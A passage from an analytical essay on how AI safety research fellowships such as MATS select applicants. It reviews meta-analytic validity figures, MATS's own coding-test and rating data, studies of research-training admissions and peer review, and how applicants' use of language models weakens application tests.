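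*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) points out that the figure for cognitive ability rests on 884 studies with nearly 89,000 people, while the figure for structured interviews rests on 105 studies with about 7,900. It also notes that an employer can buy a cognitive test ready-made, whereas someone has to design a good structured interview for each job. These are fair reasons to be less sure of the ranking, but they do not show that the interview's average is too high.

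Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, objects from the opposite direction and calls the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice". But correcting for unreliable ratings gives a better estimate of how well the chosen people will actually perform, so the corrected figure should be used to calculate gain. The uncorrected average is closer to what a program will see in its own data.

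### References, writing samples and job tryouts

Several methods that fellowships rely on have no trustworthy figure in either summary. Schmidt and Hunter gave .26 for reference checks and .44 for job tryouts, in which a person does the job for a trial period. Both figures came from a 1984 review that often reported little more than an average. The tryout figure goes back to a 1972 technical report on jobs in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues left both methods out of their ranking because they could not check how the reviewers calculated the averages. The .44 is so weakly supported that it does little to justify an expensive trial project in AI safety, but their analysis doesn't show that trials work badly.

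Assessment centers, in which candidates for management jobs complete several simulated tasks in front of trained assessors, have much better evidence. Sackett and colleagues first estimated their validity at .29, then raised it to .33 because new work suggested that ratings of managers had a reliability of only .46. The published version of that work gives .57, which would lower the estimate to about .30. So, on average, assessment centers do no better than an ordinary work sample, despite using several exercises and assessors. This comparison may be unfair to assessment centers, since they predict performance in management, which is hard to rate.

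Writing samples do not appear as a separate method in either summary. If writing is a large part of the job, a writing sample is a kind of work sample, but a general motivation letter is not. The method most similar to a good application question is the "behavioral consistency" method, in which applicants describe past achievements relevant to the job and raters score them. Schmidt and Hunter estimated its validity at .45, based on five studies in a 1979 government report that Sackett and colleagues could not obtain. Their estimate for the "point" method, which awards points for training and experience, was only .11. Asking what someone achieved is therefore plausibly more useful than counting credentials, but the evidence is too limited to say by how much.

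### What combining methods adds

Few organizations hire on a single score, and combining methods makes up for much of the validity lost in the revision. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of one or more of five methods: cognitive ability tests, conscientiousness measures, biodata, structured interviews and integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to rules at work. The average validity was .51 using the old figures and .47 using the revised ones.

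How much a second method adds depends on how much it overlaps with the first. If a program standardizes two scores and gives them equal weight,

combined validity = (first validity + second validity) ÷ √(2 + 2 × correlation between the scores).

If a structured interview has a validity of .42 and a work sample has a validity of .33, the validity of their average depends on how strongly the two scores correlate. With a correlation of .30, the average has a validity of about .47. With a correlation of .60, its validity is .42, no better than the interview alone. These correlations are assumed, but a program can calculate its own from the applicants who complete both tasks, without waiting to see how they perform as fellows. If interviewers read an applicant's work test first, the correlation will probably rise, because the test will influence the interview score.

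At the selection ratio of 5.5%, the increase from .42 to .47 raises the expected gain from about 0.85 to 0.94 standard deviations. This calculation assumes every applicant completes both tasks. A program that interviews only applicants who passed an earlier test will gain less.

With the revised figures, a cognitive ability test also adds less to the other methods. Sackett and colleagues added a sixth method, a test in which people judge how to handle situations at work. Leaving cognitive ability out of the six lowered their combined validity from .66 to .46 with the old figures, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. A program that uses several other good methods can therefore leave out a separate cognitive test.

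Fairness may be a reason not to use a cognitive ability test. In American data, the average scores of Black and White test-takers differ by .79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests, .67 on work samples and .23 in structured interviews. Replacing a cognitive test with a work sample would therefore not reduce the gap much.

### How far the figures apply to research fellowships

All these figures are for predicting overall performance in ordinary jobs, and a method's validity can change a great deal when the criterion changes. Separate meta-analyses once estimated validities of .51 for cognitive ability and .37 for assessment centers. An earlier study by Sackett and two colleagues compared the two methods using only samples in which the same people had taken both, and it checked both against the same performance ratings. The order reversed, with .44 for assessment centers and .22 for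 cognitive ability. One likely reason is that the separate studies of cognitive ability had mostly used ratings of core task performance, while those of assessment centers had used broader ratings.

Hough and Oswald (2023) argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that the match between what a method measures and what it is meant to predict explains much of the variation in validity. In their example, tests of judgment in interpersonal situations predicted performance at medical schools focused on patient care but not at those focused on basic science. Such tests might similarly be better at predicting performance in AI governance, where fellows may spend much of their time talking to officials, than in interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models. A structured format alone doesn't guarantee that an interview will have a validity of .42.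 The questions also have to cover the things that make someone good at the research in question.

Work samples and job knowledge tests suit applicants who already have the skill, because someone who has never run a machine learning experiment can't show how well they would run one after a month of training. Fellowship applicants vary widely in experience, so a task may measure ability in some and previous exposure in others. Structured interviews can work for both groups, because interviewers can ask experienced applicants about past work and newcomers about hypothetical situations. But Sackett and colleagues say the existing studies don't show whether interviews are equally valid for newcomers.

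Cognitive ability may deserve more weight in a fellowship than in an ordinary job. Sackett and colleagues describe it as a very strong predictor of performance in education and training, and a fellowship is partly training. They add that nobody had yet rechecked those figures for the error in the range restriction corrections. Kulikowski points out that cognitive ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, and research is complex. However, fellowship applicants have often already passed through selective universities or technical jobs, so they probably differ less in cognitive ability than applicants for most jobs do, which would make it less useful for choosing among them. Studies of research training are a better guide than either argument.

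Another reason for caution is that most of the studies tested people who already had the job and took the test for research, so they had little reason to exaggerate or get help. The evidence is also old. The job knowledge figure comes from a 1993 meta-analysis, the work sample figure from 2005, and the structured interview figure from 1994 and 2014. The validity of .33 for work samples therefore comes from people who did the work themselves, before applicants could ask a language model to do it. When Sackett and colleagues discussed AI in 2023, they considered employers using it to score essays and video interviews.

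## What the programs' own records show

A fellowship's own records are more relevant to its selection decisions than studies of ordinary jobs, but they cover far fewer people. MATS appears to be the only AI safety program or funder with a public comparison of application scores and later performance. Universities and science funders have studied larger groups, and at least one funder also followed the people it rejected.

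### The coding test and the mentors' ratings

MATS used the same CodeSignal coding test in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, and has scores for 499, 894 and 924 applicants, of whom 60, 72 and 117 were admitted. The scores predicted admission clearly better than guessing, with AUCs of .71, .70 and .78. Among the admitted fellows, however, the scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were close to zero or slightly negative. The analysis calls this the "CodeSignal paradox" and concludes that the test doesn't predict performance. The MATS overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

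That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the correlations alone. Range restriction lowers the correlation. Fellows who got in despite a weak coding score also usually had other strengths, which lowers it further.

Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) call this compensatory selection in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, and use professional basketball to show that it differs from range restriction. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, height did not correlate significantly with points scored, even though the players' heights ranged from 5'9" to 7'3". Short players reach the league only if they are exceptional at nearly everything else.

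Huber and colleagues also simulated ten million applicants to a degree program that admitted the top 10% on the sum of a test, grades, references and a personal statement. When the test did not predict completion, admitted students with higher test scores were less likely to finish the degree. In another simulation, the test was valid but the program gave it 30% too much weight. The correlation between test scores and completion among admitted students was only .09, yet dropping the test would have lowered the completion rate from 60% to 55%.

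### A valid test that shows no correlation

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a test has a validity of .33, the rest of the application has a validity of .50, and the two are unrelated among applicants. The program adds the two scores with equal weight and admits the top 8%. All scores have a standard deviation of 1 among applicants, so

performance = .33 × test + .50 × other evidence + everything the application doesn't capture.

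Admitting the top 8% removes about 84% of the variance in the sum. Half of the sum's variance came from the test, so the variance of test scores falls from 1 to 1 − .84/2, or .58. The covariance between the test and the other evidence (their correlation before dividing by the standard deviations) falls from 0 to −.42. Among the people admitted, the covariance between the test and performance is therefore

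.33 × .58 − .50 × .42 ≈ −.02.

Dividing by the two standard deviations, .76 and .84, gives a correlation of −.03. The program would see no relationship, although the test is as valid as a typical work sample. If it dropped the test and selected on the other evidence, its fellows would perform about 0.16 standard deviations worse on average.

So a valid test can produce a null result among fellows. Whether that explains MATS's result depends on how much the test counted in admissions, which the AUCs indicate fairly well. In the example, the test counts as much as all the other evidence combined, which would give an AUC of about .88. MATS's AUCs were .70 to .78, so its test had less influence and compensation should have been weaker. The table repeats the calculation with each cohort's AUC and acceptance rate, still assuming that the other evidence is unrelated to the test and has a validity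 of .50.

| Cohort | Observed correlation | Expected if the test's validity is .33 | Expected if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | −.11 | .18 | −.17 |
| 8.0 | −.18 | .19 | −.17 |
| 9.0 | .02 | .09 | −.23 |
| Average, weighted by number of fellows | −.09 | .15 | −.19 |

With 198 fellows in all, chance commonly moves the average by about .07 in either direction. The observed average of −.09 is more than three times that distance below what would be expected from a test with a validity of .33, and about one and a half times that distance above what would be expected from a worthless test. The best-fitting validity is around .10, and anything from zero to a little over .20 is plausible.

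Noise in the ratings doesn't change this much. If .33 and .50 are validities for true performance and the ratings have a reliability of .50, the expected average for the valid test falls from .15 to .10, still well above −.09. The test would look worse if the other evidence were weaker. If the rest of the application had a validity of only .20, a worthless test would show an average of about −.07, close to the −.09 that MATS observed.

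MATS's recommendation is therefore better supported than the argument MATS gave for it. Adding a test with a validity of .10 to other evidence with a validity of .50 raises the combined validity to .51 at best. If the test had as much influence as the coding test had in cohort 9.0, the combined validity would fall to about .48.

The ratings on separate qualities fit this account. The coding score's correlations with research execution were −.09, −.08 and −.04, but its correlations with mission alignment were −.29, −.33 and −.14. Compensation would produce this pattern if applicants with modest coding scores often got in because of their commitment to AI safety. The pattern would also appear if strong coders were less committed in the whole applicant pool, before selection. Either way, judging a coding test against an overall rating that gives mission alignment a quarter of the weight makes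 the test look worse.

### What would settle it

MATS ran regressions that predict the ratings from the coding score and the rest of the application together. If the coding test were valid and compensation were hiding its validity, the test should have a positive weight once the other evidence is held constant. MATS reports that the weight was small or negative in every cohort. This counts against the test, though the regressions leave out much of what mentors saw, such as interviews and work tests, and MATS gives no margins of error for the weights.

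A program could check the test more cleanly by giving it but hiding the scores from everyone who makes decisions. This would remove compensation on the test itself. In the worked example, the correlation among fellows would be about .37 for the valid test and 0 for a worthless one. The program could distinguish the two with a single cohort of 100 fellows, because chance commonly moves the correlation by only .10. It also wouldn't have to guess how good its other evidence is.

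Ratings from summer 2026 should help somewhat, because the coding test appears to have had less influence that year. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the test had an AUC of .61 for predicting which third-stage applicants a stream would rank, and that adding it to the composite score raised the AUC by only .011. But MATS had switched to a different coding test, so the result will be only weak evidence about the old one.

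Streams ranked five of the 14 applicants who reached the third stage through their coding scores, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. MATS says this route "added clear value", but the comparison is unfair. The 14 regular entrants had an average composite score of 0.06 out of 4, which suggests missing or failed assessments, while those admitted for their coding scores averaged 2.55. Being ranked also shows only that mentors wanted these applicants. Their ratings as fellows would be more informative and are worth following, although ratings for at most five people can't settle whether the route adds value.

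### Predicting ratings from the whole application

The MATS regressions used the coding score, level of education and three counts of skills and topics in the applicant's background, one for each level of expertise. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 they also used reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The first cohort therefore had five predictors and the other two had nine. Each regression gives an R², the share of the variance in mentors' ratings that the best-fitting formula accounts for.

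R² always flatters a formula with many predictors and few people, because the fitting process takes advantage of accidents in the data. Even random numbers would produce an average R² of the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of fellows. The usual adjustment corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (fellows − 1) ÷ (fellows − predictors − 1).

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | R² expected from random numbers | Adjusted R² |
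|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | .08 | .09 | −.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | .34 | .14 | .23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | .26 | .17 | .12 |

In cohort 7.0, the application predicted the ratings no better than random numbers would have. The adjusted figures for 8.0 and 9.0 correspond to correlations of about .48 and .34 with the ratings, which would be respectable for any hiring process. The fitted weights would predict less well if a program reused them on new fellows. By a standard formula, the weights from cohort 8.0 would account for about 12% of the variance in ratings among similar new fellows, and those from cohort 9.0 would account for none.

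MATS says that application features explain "<25%" of the variance, but its table gives .34 and .26 for two of the three cohorts. The adjusted figures are all below 25%, though MATS doesn't mention any adjustment. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows for regressions that elsewhere have 57 and 67. MATS also says in its report on the composite score that streams ranked 60–70% of the top tenth of applicants, but its table has them ranking only about 97 people in the whole top fifth. Even if all of those people were in the top tenth, they would make up less than 60% of it. None of these slips changes the main findings, but individual numbers are worth checking against the tables before relying on them.

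The reviewers' four scores are the best-supported predictors. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests them without the other predictors and finds an R² of .16 among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and .18 among 59 in cohort 9.0. Adjusted R² is about .12 in both cohorts, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly .35. Chance would rarely produce results this strong in both cohorts. The true correlation among applicants could well be higher, since range restriction and compensation both reduce correlations among fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that knowing who an applicant's referees were added no predictive value beyond these scores in cohort 9.0.

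MATS describes its selection for cohort 8.0 as fully decentralized, and doesn't explain who gave the central review scores or when. If reviewers scored the applications afterwards and knew how some fellows had done, the cohort 8.0 result is much weaker evidence. Cohort 9.0 doesn't have this problem.

The same analysis tried a language model in place of the reviewers. The model sorted each applicant's skills and topics into "familiar", "applied" and "expert", and the three counts gave R² values of .05 and .06, or about .01 after adjustment. This doesn't show that people read applications better than language models do, because the reviewers gave considered scores for relevant qualities, while the model's output was reduced to counts of items. Running the full summer 2026 rubric on the older applications would be a fairer comparison. MATS never did this, but it could be done now.

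### Predicting publications

The overview calls the reviewers' score for publication record the most consistent signal and recommends keeping it. The score contributed most to predicting fellows' later publications in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Overall, MATS reports AUCs of .72, .76, .78 and .75 for predicting whether fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 would publish, and describes this as moderate signal.

MATS calculated these AUCs on the same people it had used to fit the formulas, in groups of only 42, 26, 21 and 87. If the formulas had five predictors in the two older cohorts and nine in the newer ones, replacing those predictors with random numbers and fitting by ordinary methods would have given average AUCs of roughly .71, .78, .90 and .75. MATS warns that its figures are probably optimistic, but by this calculation they are no evidence that the formulas can predict anything. To test such a formula,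 a program has to fit it on one cohort and try it on another.

That leaves the publication record as the steadiest of several weak signals. The analysis included 21 fellows from cohort 8.0, and only 13 of the cohort 9.0 fellows in it had published. MATS also reports that no feature consistently predicted mentors' ratings strongly. The best reason to keep the score is that people who have finished and published research can ordinarily be expected to do so again.

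Some support for this comes from later in research careers. Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*, traced 363 people who had earned biomedical PhDs at the University of Colorado. The 40 who had become faculty members at PhD-granting universities had published an average of 2.25 first-author papers from their doctoral work, compared with 1.63 for everyone else. Each additional first-author paper multiplied the odds of a faculty post by about 1.6, after adjusting for sex and time since graduation. Papers on which the student wasn't first author made no difference, which suggests counting only work that the applicant led.

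"Predoctoral" here means published during the PhD or within a year of it, so the study doesn't cover papers written before admission. Hiring committees also read publication lists, so the papers may have helped people get the jobs without showing that those people were better researchers.

### The composite score and an independent task

MATS has no mentors' ratings yet for summer 2026, but it has one outside measure. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that gave selected applicants a five-hour research engineering task, designed independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares task scores with composite scores for the 87 people who finished. The correlation was .05, with a 95% interval from −.17 to .26. The coding test's correlation with task scores was slightly higher, at .15, but its interval also included zero.

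This result is disappointing for a score that decided who reached the third stage, but it isn't strong evidence that the score is bad. A validity of .33 falls to about .13 among the top 5.5% of scorers, and .13 is well inside the interval. The 87 people had also passed the stream's own review, and those with lower composite scores may have needed other strengths to pass it, which would lower the correlation further. The task also measures research engineering, while half of the composite is about research skills. MATS could learn more by giving the same task to a few dozen applicants chosen at random from the whole pool.

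Programs also can't easily tell from cohort comparisons whether a new process works. MATS reports that average ratings hardly changed between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, and doubts that a better process would raise them much. But its table shows that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in cohort 9.0, the first with partial central review. Different mentors gave those ratings, so the rise may have nothing to do with selection. The absence of a rise would also be weak evidence that a new process had failed. Increasing a process's validity from .20 to .30 would raise the average by less than 0.2 standard deviations at these acceptance rates, and chance alone often produces a difference of 0.14 between two cohorts of 100.

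### Selecting people for research training

Universities have much longer records. The largest recent study concerns American MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to do medical research. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 alumni of 80 programs who had finished their training. They tried to predict who would finish within eight years, who would choose a specialty and a workplace suited to research, and who would spend at least half their working time on research. They used college grades, scores on the medical school admission test, the number of years between college and the program, and some demographic information. They fitted a formula on 70% of the alumni and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this twenty times, and found that the application data predicted none of the outcomes.

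Brass and colleagues also examined 593 people who had entered the programs at two universities, Pennsylvania and Albert Einstein. For this group, they had the admissions committee's overall score, which covered the whole application and the interviews. Even with this score, they couldn't predict who would leave without both degrees, as 70 people did, or how many papers the students would publish.

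These results are discouraging, especially for anyone who hopes that reading the whole application carefully will succeed where grades and test scores fail. But the study set a high standard. Brass and colleagues treated an AUC of .70 as the lowest acceptable result because they wanted to predict what individual applicants would do. When half the people succeed, an AUC of .70 corresponds to a correlation of about .35, so a predictor as good as the average work sample would narrowly fail. In the national data, alumni with suitable and unsuitable workplaces differed significantly in average test scores, though their scores overlapped heavily. Differences like that can still help a program choose a hundred people from thousands.

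Brass and colleagues point out that everyone in the study had been admitted. This matters most for the committee's score, because the committee used that judgment to choose them, and less for grades, which ranged from 2.09 to 4.00 among the alumni.

The study gives reason to be cautious about trusting experienced selectors. In an earlier survey, more than 70% of program directors thought that years spent working between college and the program definitely or probably predicted who would finish, but the study found that they did not. Over a decade, the share of new students with at least one such year still rose from about half to more than three-quarters, presumably in part because applicants believed that committees wanted it.

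Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied 280 biomedical PhD students at the University of North Carolina. Scores on the GRE (the standard American test for graduate admissions), grades, months of research experience and interview ratings didn't distinguish students who published several first-author papers from those who published none. Referees' ratings distinguished them to some extent. The 78 students with the best ratings averaged 1.9 first-author papers, compared with about 1.1 for those with weaker ratings.

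The positive result deserves more trust than the null results. The university used all these measures to select students, which probably weakened all the correlations, and the referees' ratings still predicted something. But Hall and colleagues tested many measures, and one of them could have stood out by chance. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) also found that GRE scores didn't predict first-author papers or PhD completion at Vanderbilt University. Studies like these include only admitted students, so they can't show whether a university should ignore GRE scores when choosing among all its applicants. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) makes this objection to a study of physics students, and adds that a larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Even a sample of 4,659 admitted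 people gives a precise estimate only of the correlation among admitted people, when the university needs the correlation among applicants.

### Committees that choose among strong applicants

Programs can avoid this problem by also tracking the applicants they reject. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) did this for the postdoctoral fellowships of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). An expert interviewed each applicant, each committee member scored the applicant from 1 to 10, and the committee decided after a discussion. Of 668 applicants in 1998, 130 got a fellowship. Over roughly the next seven years, the fellows published 31% more papers than the rejected applicants, and the fellows' papers received 22% more citations.

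That is about 10 papers compared with 7.7, a gap of roughly 0.39 standard deviations. A score with a validity of .22 would produce such a gap if the committee funded the top fifth of applicants. The committee's real validity for predicting papers may have been lower, since the fellowship paid for up to two years of research and may itself have helped people publish. The committee also seems to have been better at recognizing past success than at predicting future success. Papers that successful applicants had published *before* applying had 53% more citations than those of rejected applicants. Bornmann and colleagues classify between 26% and 48% of the decisions as errors, depending on the measure.

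David del Álamo (2026), in *Selecting the best..from the best*, draws a harsher conclusion from his time running the same fellowship program and his study of its applicants. He says that in peer review, reviewers can tell very good applicants from very bad ones but fail when choosing among very good ones. Funders now have to make that harder choice far more often. EMBO funded about half of its applicants in the 1970s and 16% in 2015. In the European Union's postdoctoral scheme, applicants in the life sciences needed a score of 96.8 out of 100 in 2025.

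Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found something similar for medical research grants in the United States. Among 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, the exact score was a poor predictor of how productive the grant would be.

Any score of moderate validity would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that reviewers' judgment gets worse near the top. If a score has a validity of .33 and a program admits 5.5% of applicants, a typical admitted applicant will turn out to be a better fellow than an average applicant about 69% of the time, but better than someone who only just missed the cut-off 54% of the time. A fellowship can therefore have good reason to trust its process for rejecting most applicants but very little reason to trust it for choosing the last few dozen fellows. Gathering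 new evidence about the applicants near the cut-off is a better use of extra effort than arguing over small differences in their existing scores.

### Yale's effective altruism fellowship

Apart from MATS's, the record closest to the AI safety community comes from a student effective altruism group at Yale University. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. McCurdy and Woodside, of the Yale group, compared applicants' interview scores for its introductory fellowship with how involved the fellows later became. Interviewers rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The organizers later ranked the fellows by engagement, from those who dropped out to those who went on to lead the group. Over four rounds, the rank correlations between interview scores and engagement were −.23,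 .10, .01 and −.07.

McCurdy and Woodside concluded that their scoring had failed, and decided to accept everyone above a basic standard. Commenters on their post raised range restriction and the basketball example. The organizers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, which is a fair answer for those rounds. A simpler problem is that each round had only about 15 fellows. With groups that small, chance commonly moves a single correlation by .27 and the average of all four by about .13. The average was −.05, and the sample is too small to rule out a true correlation of .13, the uncorrected figure for unstructured interviews in ordinary jobs.

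The decision to stop being selective may have been right anyway. The fellowship was cheap to expand because former fellows could lead the discussion groups, and the organizers had noticed that some people they had barely accepted became very active. Rejecting someone who would have thrived was therefore a larger loss than admitting someone who drifted away. Each place at MATS is far more expensive, so admitting someone who drifts away is a larger loss there.

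The Yale group also made a better test possible in fall 2020 by admitting everyone it interviewed. Comparing those applicants' interview scores with their later engagement would avoid the distortion caused by selecting people by interview.

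## How language model help changes what a test measures

Psychologists' published estimates of how well a test predicts performance may no longer hold when applicants can use a language model, and the test can become either more or less predictive. A model can help weak applicants more than strong ones, so scores bunch together. It can help only the applicants who choose to use it, so scores partly reflect willingness to use one. It can remove the effort that used to signal interest in the program. Scores can also start to reflect how well applicants work with a model, a skill a fellowship may want to select for.

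### When weak applicants catch up

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investment, treats an application as a sum:

quality of the application = effort + expertise + boost from the model + noise.

An evaluator sees only the combined result of an applicant's ability and the language model's help. If the model raised everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. If it helps nonexperts more than experts, the two groups' applications become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts much more, the gap widens and evaluators can recognize experts more easily.

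In experiments in 2023, 343 people wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and 801 evaluators guessed whether each writer had experience in the field. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts more than non-experts, and the evaluators became more accurate. About half the pitches came from experts, and answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of .25. The study's counts imply that the evaluators did worse than this even without ChatGPT, with an error of about .30. The experiments show that ChatGPT can make evaluators more or less accurate, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a good test would lose.

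Riedl and Weidmann measured the bunching more directly in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), using data from Chang and colleagues (2025). In that data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. The variance in people's ability was 59% smaller with a model's help, so the standard deviation was about 35% smaller.

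Bunching can make a test less valid because graders' disagreements and luck don't shrink along with the real differences between applicants. It would do no harm if applicants stayed in the same order and scoring were perfect. If 70% of the variance in a test's scores comes from real differences and 30% from error, and the variance from real differences then shrinks by 59%, it makes up only about 49% of the variance that remains. A validity of .33 would fall to about .28. More graders or more questions could recover this loss.

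### When the model can do the task alone

Weak applicants catch up completely if the model can do the whole task. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, analyze this case using the *AI floor*, the chance that an applicant passes a task by sending in the language model's own output. They assume that anyone who can do the human part of a task passes, and that everyone else falls back on the model. The chance of passing is then

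P(θ) = c + (1 − c) × F(θ).

Here θ (theta) is the applicant's skill, F(θ) is the chance that someone with that skill can do the human part, c is the AI floor, and P(θ) is the chance of passing. Test designers use the same formula for multiple-choice questions, where c is the chance of passing by guessing. With four options that chance is about 0.25, but an AI floor can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

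Suppose a task has an AI floor of .6, and each of 100 applicants has an even chance of being able to do the human part. About 50 pass through their own skill, and about 30 of the other 50 pass with the model's output, so P is .8. Without the floor, a pass would prove that an applicant has the skill, but with it, a pass raises the chance only from 50% to 62.5%.

The standard measure of how precisely a task locates someone's skill is its *information*. The AI floor multiplies the information by

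1 − c/P(θ).

With c = .6 and P = .8, this is 1 − .75, so a quarter of the information remains. A program would need about four times as many such tasks to get the same precision, so a three-hour work test would take twelve hours. The loss is greater for weaker applicants. For someone with a 10% chance of doing the human part, P is .64 and about 6% of the information remains.

Under the same model, if half the applicants can do the human part of a single pass/fail task, a floor of c multiplies the task's validity (the correlation between passing and later performance) by √((1 − c)/(1 + c)). A floor of .6 halves the validity, for example from .33 to about .17.

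Unlike the success rate of guessing, the floor can be estimated before any applicant sees the task, by running the model on it repeatedly. This takes many runs. If the model fails all five runs, the program can be 95% confident only that the floor is below about .45. Showing with the same confidence that it is below .10 takes 29 failures in a row. The program has to repeat the runs for each new model.

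Peh and colleagues saved about 700 such runs in October 2026, using a current commercial model and several low-effort strategies. Many familiar ways of making a task harder didn't work. The model identified conflicting figures in the materials and followed a written rule in 10 out of 10 runs each, and it corrected every error in a draft in 15 out of 15 when it also had the source. Ten of the first 16 questions met the admission standard against an applicant who only pasted in the task. Only three of those still met it in every condition against stronger low-effort strategies, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message to the model.

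In a later grading test, one of 155 plain copiers reached the passing standard, and another 85 reached the basic level below it. That is a good result for carefully screened questions, but it is weak evidence about ordinary application tasks. Peh and colleagues had revised their questions against the same model, and the 155 runs did not include the stronger strategies. Some questions also required candidates to explain their work with the model switched off, so good copied work could still fail. No real applicants took part. Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product, so they have an interest in showing that it resists copying. The formula doesn't depend on their simulations, but it simplifies what people do. Real applicants often edit the model's output and sometimes fail tasks they could have done.

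### When only some applicants copy

Many programs forbid language models, as MATS generally does. Some applicants will obey and others won't, so the ranking will mix scores that mean quite different things.

Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places and take a test with a validity of .33. Then 30% of them, regardless of ability, submit a model's output instead of their own work. The output scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average honest applicant, with a spread of only 0.3. The standard deviation of all the scores together is

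√(.7 × 1² + .3 × 0.3² + .7 × .3 × 1.5²) ≈ 1.10.

The first two terms are the variation within each group, and the third comes from the difference between the groups. Only honest scores predict performance, so the correlation falls to .7 × .33 ÷ 1.10, or about .21.

To fill 120 places, the program must set its cut-off 1.87 standard deviations above honest applicants' average score. About 11% of copiers score above that, compared with 3% of honest applicants, so about 72 places go to copiers and 48 to honest applicants. The copiers are average performers, while the 48 honest applicants perform about 0.75 standard deviations above average. The whole cohort therefore averages 0.30 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.67 if nobody had copied.

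The correlation has fallen by about a third, but the gain from selection has fallen by more than half. The gain is below the 0.43 you would get by multiplying the new correlation by the usual average score of 2.0, because the scores no longer follow a bell curve and copiers are heavily overrepresented just above the cut-off.

The table varies the assumptions. In the last two rows, copiers later perform 0.35 standard deviations better or worse than the average applicant.

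| Who copies, and how well the model scores | Correlation | Places that go to copiers | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | .33 | 0% | 0.67 |
| 10% copy, model scores 1.5 | .28 | 35% | 0.46 |
| 30% copy, model scores 1.0 | .24 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 30% copy, model scores 1.5 | .21 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 30% copy, model scores 2.0 | .18 | 86% | 0.12 |
| 30% copy, model scores 1.5, abler applicants copy more | .34 | 64% | 0.43 |
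| 30% copy, model scores 1.5, weaker applicants copy more | .06 | 57% | 0.17 |

A better model reduces the gain much more than it reduces the correlation. When the model's average score rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the gain drops from 0.52 to 0.12, while the correlation drops from .24 to .18.

The correlation is most misleading when abler applicants copy more. It is slightly higher than with no copying, because copying is now a sign of ability and comes with a high score. A program that checked only the correlation would conclude that its test still worked, but the gain has fallen by a third because most places go to people who are only a little better than average.

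The cut-off's position relative to the model's usual score matters most. If the program took only the top 1%, most copiers would fall short and the gain would be 0.72 out of a possible 0.88. Copying does much more harm to an early filter. If the program used this test to choose 600 of the 2,200 for the next stage, about 77% of those who advanced would be copiers, and an honest applicant's chance of advancing would fall from 27% to 9%. Even if later stages removed the copiers, they couldn't recover the honest applicants whom the filter had rejected.

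A copying rate of 30% is realistic. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 applications to a teaching fellowship in Ghana in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became widely available. A detection program classified 32% of the applications as written entirely by a language model, and 60% of applicants had at least one essay that it classified this way.

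The evidence is less clear on whether copiers are better or worse than other applicants. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic relationship between applicants' self-reported use of AI and their scores for potential job fit. Warnings about the consequences reduced reported use. The lack of a relationship gives some support to the assumption that copying is unrelated to ability, but people who ignore such a warning may also be less willing to admit using AI.

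An older simulation by Richard Landers and Paul Sackett gave more reassuring results about cheating on online tests. As *Do test cheats matter if you test enough people?* (Fradera, 2013) describes it, cheating raised a person's score by half or one standard deviation, and the employer took the top half of applicants. With no cheating, those hired averaged 0.24 standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the number of applicants kept that average at 0.24 even when 70% cheated, provided that cheating had the smaller effect and weak applicants were slightly more likely to cheat. Results were far worse under other conditions, and in some of them the employer would have done better by hiring at random, according to NeoAcademic's *Even If Job Applicants Cheat, Online Testing May Still Increase Job Performance* (2012).

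This is only partly reassuring for fellowships. Cheaters in the simulation added to their own scores, which still partly reflected their ability, whereas a copied answer replaces the applicant's own. A larger pool may also be weaker, since a tool that makes applying almost effortless may attract less serious applicants.

### When the task stops costing effort

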